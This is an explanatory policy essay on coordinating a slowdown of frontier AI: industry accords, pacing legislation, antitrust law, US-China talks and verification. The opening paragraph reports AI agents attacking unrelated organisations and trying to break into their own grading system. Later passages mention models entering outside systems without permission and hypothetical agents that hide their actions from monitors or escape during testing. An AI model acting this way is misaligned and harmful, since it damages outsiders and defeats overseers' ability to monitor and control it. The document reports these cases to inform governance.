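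The same month, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside organisations. By Amodei's account, the targets were unrelated to the agents' task. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

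That forecast is his own, but more than one company has had such incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident. Developers had therefore seen that racing could harm outsiders in ways that also brought the developers lawsuits and political trouble.

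On 12 September Amodei proposed a three-step plan:

1. Every frontier developer would host embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The steps can overlap, but the evaluators matter most for the other two steps, because a company that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. Amodei argued that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spent the time on alignment.

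The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Altman, Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all backed the proposal within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reports the White House science adviser's reply that developers were free to stop if they believed their products were dangerous. The adviser was right about any single company, but a company that stops alone gets the 2 in the example. All the developers whose leaders had endorsed a slower pace were still building.

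### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for all artificial intelligence.

Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

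- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including its potential to help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

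The layers are sensible because each can catch a failure in the one before. In the Hugging Face case, for example, an outside auditor might have asked why the agents could reach the internet. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, though the text leaves room for laws later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, Basu reports.

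None of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A developer could comply fully and still race, as long as it monitored itself. The Accord is better understood as preparation for a speed limit, because companies that already have outside auditors could later ask them to verify one. But these auditors could be much weaker than the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, since a short annual visit might be enough to satisfy the Accord.

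### What companies do alone and what they want from everyone

On 30 November Amodei moved from a voluntary plan to an outline for federal law. His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them:

- **Risk assessment:** companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
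- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both their release and their training.
- **Embedded evaluators:** the law would require every frontier developer to host them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier:** beyond certain levels of capability, a developer could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety and security.

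Amodei also opposes weakening liability for harm, so a company that followed these rules could still lose a lawsuit if it had been careless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and adds that liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives. Ball's scheme of private certifiers, by contrast, would protect complying developers from some claims.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for OpenAI. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, a statistic that normally shows how well a model predicts text. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, objects in a comment on the proposal that a limit that keeps evolving is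 really no limit. He would be right if OpenAI could raise the limit whenever it liked, but the limit could still slow OpenAI down if a regulator had to approve each increase.

The proposals are easy to confuse with commitments, so the table separates them. All the companies in it also signed the Accord.

| Company | What it has done or promised by itself | What it or its leaders support for everyone |
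|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a 14-day wait before new models help to improve their successors, and a delay to its next training run | The five legislative principles, and a joint pause if others verifiably take part |
| OpenAI | A promise to host embedded evaluators, and an 11-day pause in its most advanced training after a security failure | Shared limits on capability, and proof of safeguards at each threshold |
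| Google and xAI | The Accord's controls and audits | Amodei's September plan, which Hassabis and Musk endorsed |
| Meta | The Accord's controls and audits | Tools for pacing, according to its chief scientist, who signed the July statement |

None of these companies has made a legally enforceable promise to slow down. Anthropic went furthest, but Parekh reports that Amodei describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait also applies only to research on making future models more capable, so staff can use the new model for safety and security work immediately.

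Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic is therefore prepared to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The example would lead us to expect this from a company that cares somewhat about harm and also fears falling behind, though a critic could call it hypocrisy. Rivals could easily test whether competition has been holding Anthropic back. If OpenAI and Google adopted a 14-day wait and Anthropic then refused to lengthen its own, we would have good reason to doubt it.

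Anthropic's caution also takes staff away from capability work. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others. Constantin adds that the day before Amodei announced the delay, rival Google DeepMind publicly credited self-improvement, the practice Amodei wants to slow, for a leap in its Gemini models.

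The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic also came at different times. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that delaying puts them at a competitive disadvantage. In the example, two developers that took turns to pace would each earn 6 on average, and the harm would be 6 each time. That is better than a constant race, but they would earn more and do no harm if they paced at the same time.

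### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Companies that wanted to slow down together would have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust rule on agreements between competitors. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn some kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. A promise by several companies not to develop or release new models looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

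Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, add precautions, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four ways to set up such a scheme.

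Each developer could decide for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The developers could instead sign a contract with one another that obliged them all to pause, but courts might condemn that without examining its effects. Or each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one model failed. This is easier to defend if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion, but one developer's failure would still reduce another's output. Finally, a law could require the pause. Developers who obeyed it would have no antitrust problem, because they would not be conspiring.

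Other kinds of cooperation raise fewer antitrust problems. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, which restricted neither company's output. Developers can also publish safety methods, and courts generally judge groups that develop technical standards under the more lenient rule of reason. The Accord's regular meetings on standards should therefore be fairly safe, as long as nobody uses them to agree on prices or release dates. Embedded evaluators are safer still, because a company can invite them without asking its rivals.

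In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and start assisting that rival. Felstead thinks OpenAI could legally decide on its own to stop competing. But the rival would presumably have to agree to the assistance, and a court might treat the arrangement as a conspiracy to restrict output.

A developer could argue in court that the pause prevented a catastrophe, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. Engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and damages of three times the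 plaintiffs' losses.

The most effective agreements to slow down are also the easiest to challenge in court. A serious pause needs clear commitments, notice of failures, inspections and a penalty for cheating, and each of these helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. If the companies keep their understanding vague to protect themselves, none of them can be sure that the others will comply.

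Federal officials could reduce the risk without a new statute. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into what guidance to give competitors on working together, and Felstead wants them to explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. But their guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the banks that left the climate alliance had reason to fear both.

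Congress could solve the problem much more completely by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, as Amodei's last principle would. More narrowly, it could permit agreements to pause that meet conditions such as independent tests, a fixed time limit and a ban on discussing prices. Felstead warns against a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

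Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a joint pause, but it does not prevent a developer from lengthening its own delays, opening itself to evaluators or supporting legislation. When a company blames the law for its failure to coordinate, we can ask whether it has already done these things.

### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Some critics suspect that pacing would mainly benefit the companies already in front. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. A company in that position might welcome a rule that slowed everyone down. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant this as reassurance, but the critics fear that pacing would protect the leaders' commercial advantage.

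His defenders can reply that he wants lighter rules for smaller companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on young companies that do not work at the frontier. This would help a start-up building a medical chatbot, but not a company that is trying to catch up with Anthropic and will soon be close enough for the rules to apply.

A legal limit on AI development can strengthen or weaken the leading company's position, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some measure of capability, a follower's score 90, and both improve by 2 points a month. The follower is five months behind. If a law halves both companies' speed, the gap stays at 10 points but the follower is now ten months behind, so the leader's position is more secure. If the law instead forbids anyone to go above 104 until safety research catches up, the leader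 must stop after two months, and the follower reaches the same score after seven.

Amodei's principles include both kinds of limit. The capability thresholds would work like the ceiling until a company met the safety requirements for going higher. A wealthy company might meet them first. For example, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and a small rival might lack the staff to do the same. The waiting period would hold back only the leader if it covered only models that advanced the industry's frontier, but followers would have to wait too if it covered every company's best new model.

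Critics are therefore right to examine the details, and Anthropic should not be the one to write them. But the objection does not apply to every form of pacing, since a ceiling can make the leader lose its lead. Legislators could also pay for some of the security work smaller developers would need, or let them use a shared facility.

### What real coordination would look like

Essays and endorsements are weak evidence because they cost almost nothing. A pause after a company's own accident is only slightly better.

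Written terms would be a more serious sign. Anthropic has argued that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A draft that answered these questions would let outsiders check whether the companies meant the same thing by "pacing". If the companies worried about antitrust law, they could send the draft to the Justice Department, which can tell a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. If a company refused to ask, its claim that the law was stopping it would be hard to believe.

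The companies' lobbying would be informative too. Many chief executives can support "shared standards", but a bill has to include a number, such as a 60-day wait or a particular score on a test. Anthropic and OpenAI would be accepting a restriction on themselves if they supported a bill whose threshold their own next models would reach. Lobbying to raise the threshold just above those models would suggest that the November proposals meant little.

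Evaluators will also have to publish bad news at some point. If they work inside several companies for a year and never report a broken commitment, the companies may be behaving very well, or the evaluators may lack access or be afraid of losing it. It would be reassuring if evaluators published a critical report, the company corrected the problem, and the same evaluators were still working there a month later.

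The sign of cooperation that would be hardest to fake is a company delaying its own model because of a problem found in a rival's. Suppose evaluators at Google find that a new model can hide its actions from the software that monitors it, and Google warns OpenAI. OpenAI has a similar model ready for release, and its own tests have found nothing wrong. OpenAI would give up revenue by holding the model back while researchers investigate. But if it releases the model and takes Google's customers, Google's managers will have a good reason to keep the next warning to themselves.

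## Can coordination extend to China and the rest of the world?

If the leading American developers agreed to slow down, and Congress made the agreement lawful and binding, three groups could still carry on. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai answer to a different government. Companies that publish a model's weights give its capabilities to people outside the agreement. And a government can train models for its own army or intelligence service without selling them, so customers and outside evaluators may never see them.

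The developers that did not sign the White House Accord include an American company, Amazon. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model for anyone to download.

### How far behind the others are

On general ability, the best downloadable models are about three or four months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each model's score on a broad index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with about three in an estimate from October 2025, so downloadable models have roughly kept pace with the frontier.

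Chinese models are further behind in hacking. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten for earlier ones. American and British government testers had Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to NIST, the American standards agency.

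A model several months behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

These estimates cover only released models. Developers on both sides may have better unreleased ones, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### How much time a short lead buys

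Suppose the leaders are four months ahead and everyone is improving at the same speed. If the leaders stop, the others catch up in four months. If the leaders halve their speed, the others need eight months to catch up, but the leaders make four months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, the leaders gain four extra months for safety work before losing the lead.

This holds for any speed. If the lead is *L* months and the leaders work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed, the others catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. At full speed, the leaders would have made the same progress in *s* times that long, so the delay is always *L* months. By Raschka's measure, *L* is about three months, whereas Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. One of the 90-day waits he wants the law to require would use up nearly the whole lead if it delayed the next model by its full length.

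The leaders might get more time than this, because their rivals' speed depends partly on theirs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, Moonshot would improve more slowly when Anthropic had no new model to copy. But nobody knows by how much, and a Chinese developer with enough chips could overtake a leader that had stopped. A slowdown of a year or more would probably need China's participation.

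### What Chinese developers are trying to do

Chinese developers want customers, much as American ones do. Alibaba and Tencent have public shareholders. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). DeepSeek has depended less on outside investors because it grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, helped set up. In 2024 Liang said his difficulty was getting advanced chips, not money.

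The Communist Party has more power over Chinese AI developers than any shareholder does. Anthropic emphasises that these companies fall under the party's jurisdiction, and few would expect one to take the armed forces to court, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The party could use this power to stop a dangerous training run within days, or to demand a model for surveillance. How a Chinese developer acted in a crisis would depend heavily on what the party's leaders wanted.

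Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth and sought self-sufficiency in it, while also discussing catastrophic risks more concretely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

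In some respects, Chinese law already regulates companies more closely than American federal law does. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots with the internet regulator after a security assessment. Much of that assessment covers the chatbot's output, including on politics. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies told companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Rules on catastrophic risks are much less binding. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, offers guidance, and a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements.

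Official views of the danger also seem to be changing. In November 2025 a major state think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and AI's use in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI follows Chinese policy more closely than most outsiders can, but it also works with some of the laboratories it covers.

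### What they have promised and done

The state-owned newspaper China Daily notes that seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They renewed and slightly expanded these in 2025, though DeepSeek and some others did not take part. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, though compliance was uneven worldwide. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has done more than most companies, publishing a framework for managing frontier risks together with the results of its own tests.

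The safeguards on Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the American and British tests. Before releasing the new model's weights, Moonshot measured how well it could write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Reducing the ability matters more for a downloadable model than for a closed one, because users can fairly easily retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, but restoring a skill it lacks takes more work. Moonshot announced the change itself, and Maier pointed out that outsiders could not check its figures until the weights were released.

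Among other companies, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and ByteDance has set up a new safety department. We know too little about either step to tell whether it changed a decision that would have cost the company money.

Chinese developers have published less about safety than leading American developers, which partly explains their low marks in the Future of Life Institute's July index. The institute calls inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one. The record doesn't show that Chinese engineers or managers care less than their American counterparts about preventing catastrophe.

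### The hotline and the talks around it

The two governments have moved faster than their companies. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), this was the only notable American-Chinese agreement on frontier AI by early 2025. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. In Washington that September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

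A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape during a test and attack American hospitals. Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. If the company had told Beijing, and Beijing was willing to admit what had happened, a quick call could clear up the mistake and help both sides stop the agents.

Besides the hotline, the US and Chinese governments planned a regular dialogue, due to meet by November, but neither agreed to slow AI development (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", though Xi said during his visit that AI must stay under human control.

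By November the hotline was still not in place. AFP expected the two presidents to try to bring the idea "closer to fruition" that week (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Standard). Trump then rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Beijing could take the danger seriously and still reject an equal slowdown. Because China is behind, it would take longer to close the gap under an equal slowdown, but it could catch up under a fixed ceiling on capability. Beijing should therefore find a ceiling more attractive than a slowdown, and Washington should find it less attractive. Amodei has promised Americans that pacing would not sacrifice their country's lead, but preserving that lead would make the offer unappealing to Beijing.

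The two countries also lack some of the offices they would need to manage an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can test models and set thresholds, the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process". The US reportedly planned for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the talks. One analyst in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* expected the talks to start by defining basic terms, such as "frontier model".

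### The United Nations and the summits

Wider international bodies have made the most progress in agreeing on evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio (2026) chairs, has an advisory panel of people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including US allies and rivals such as China. The panel gives technical comments and doesn't endorse any policy, which helps explain why so many governments can take part. The summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 also produced the Seoul commitments, but those have no legal force.

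The usual model for such work is the United Nations' climate panel, which took nearly a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 article on the OECD's website. The article supports having the United Nations build agreement among governments while a separate group of experts reports quickly on extreme risks. This seems sensible, since AI can change a lot in three months and diplomacy usually takes longer.

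China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, though Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the details and timetable vague in 2025. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. These partnerships may give poorer countries useful technology, but they could also divide the world into an American group and a Chinese one.

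In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding recommend starting with farming, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity, where countries can work together with fewer security worries. Such projects would help officials get to know one another. But only cybersecurity is closely related to the problem of pacing, and sharing crop forecasts doesn't help either side check for secret training runs.

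### What inspectors would have to check

A government that slows down its own developers will want proof that the other side has done the same. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* compares the tools for verifying this with those that made nuclear agreements possible.

| What to check | What inspectors could use | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records, power use, satellite images, visits to data centres | Smuggled chips, or production that a country keeps secret |
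| Large training runs | Data centres' records, and repeats of some of the calculations | Undeclared sites, or one run spread over many small sites |
| AI doing AI research | Access to a developer's staff, internal models and records | Research that looks like ordinary use of a model |

Chips are the easiest to track because they are physical objects. Few factories can make the best ones, and a data centre with 100,000 of them draws more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. But Kratsios has also alleged that Moonshot had Nvidia chips that American law keeps out of China. If so, even now the US government doesn't know where all the restricted chips are.

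Training runs are harder to check, but inspectors would not have to watch everything. Suppose a developer secretly uses 5 per cent of a declared data centre's hours for a forbidden run. If inspectors repeated the calculations from 60 randomly chosen hours, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one forbidden hour, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. The developer would have to save enough of its work for inspectors to repeat the calculations, and the inspectors would need to be able to recognise a forbidden run. The method would not detect runs in data centres the inspectors didn't know existed.

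Automated research is the hardest to check and probably the most important. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to run AI researchers. Evaluators embedded in a company could tell the difference, but Anthropic would be unlikely to host Chinese officials, or DeepSeek American ones. Inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable. So might a sealed device that reported only whether a data centre had kept to the rules, if both governments could verify that nobody had tampered with it.

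In this respect AI resembles biology more than nuclear weapons. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early. IFP similarly suggests using the US-China dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

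Downloadable models are easy for foreign governments to test. American and British officials could test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's permission, whereas Chinese officials cannot examine the weights of a closed American model. But the American and British officials could test Kimi K3 only after its weights had been released, when it was too late to recall the model.

### Whether to keep restricting chips

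Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while ["holding the line on export controls"](https://darioamodei.com/post/we-must-pace-the-frontier-part-2).

 In June Amodei proposed that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries.

The best argument for combining the two is that a lead gives the leaders time. If they can gain only as many months as they are ahead, a larger lead gives them more time for safety work without anyone else's consent. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told American senators that access to chips is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Chinese executives have supported part of this argument. A Tencent vice-president called computing resources the most severe problem, and Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to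 get the same results, as CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it gains commercially from the controls it recommends.

Opponents think the controls make an agreement less likely. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, argues against treating AI as a winner-take-all race to AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expects its rival to become unbeatable may take more risks to keep up. It may also build its own chip industry, whose chips would be harder for inspectors to count than Nvidia's.

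The events of 2026 partly fit both views. China agreed to a hotline while the controls were in force, so the controls do not rule out all cooperation. But a slowdown would require China to make a large sacrifice, whereas a hotline requires almost none.

Washington could also bargain with the controls, offering China more chips in return for inspections and a limit on how it used them. This would work only if Washington were willing to relax the controls and inspectors could detect cheating before the extra chips had made much difference. Amodei's coalition would eventually admit countries that met its standards, but one of those standards is rejecting AI-powered repression. China's government is unlikely to accept that, so China may be unable to join. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set terms that China could meet, and combined trade penalties with money and extra time for poorer countries.

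### Who gets to decide for everyone else

Even an agreement between the United States and China would leave out nearly four-fifths of humanity. Ryan, a former United Nations official, objects to Amodei's coalition on these grounds. An AI-designed disease would spread beyond the coalition, and countries with few hospital beds or weak cyber defences might suffer most. Yet developing countries appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan thinks the coalition would struggle to inspect places outside it, and that people are less likely to follow rules they did not help make.

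Defenders can reply that waiting for everyone would also be a decision on everyone's behalf, because the rest of the world bears the risk if a few companies keep racing while 190 governments negotiate. Amodei describes the coalition as a start, hopes the whole world will eventually join, and would leave each country in charge of its own affairs. He also argues that pacing would give the public more time to debate how to use AI.

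This is a good defence of a temporary slowdown, because a country can release a model later but cannot take back weights it has published. It is a weaker defence of deciding who may buy chips, which could shape other countries' economies for decades. Delay can also harm people in other countries. For example, a patient in Nigeria may wait longer for a treatment because of a decision in Washington that Nigerians had no vote on.

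Ryan proposes a United Nations process on verification, a central role for the most exposed countries in setting testing standards, inspections that draw on arms control experience, and a body with broad membership that could certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. This body would need the consent of the countries that build the systems, and Trump has already rejected global regulation. Even if every government had a vote, many people would still have no say, because many governments do not answer to their citizens.

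Giving other countries a say in the tests would be much easier. American evaluators naturally check whether a model can break into an American company's network. People in a country where most payments go through one mobile-phone service would also want to know whether the model could shut that service down. Experts there could help write that test now, if somebody paid for their time and gave them access to the models, and a developer could run it before the next release without waiting for a treaty.
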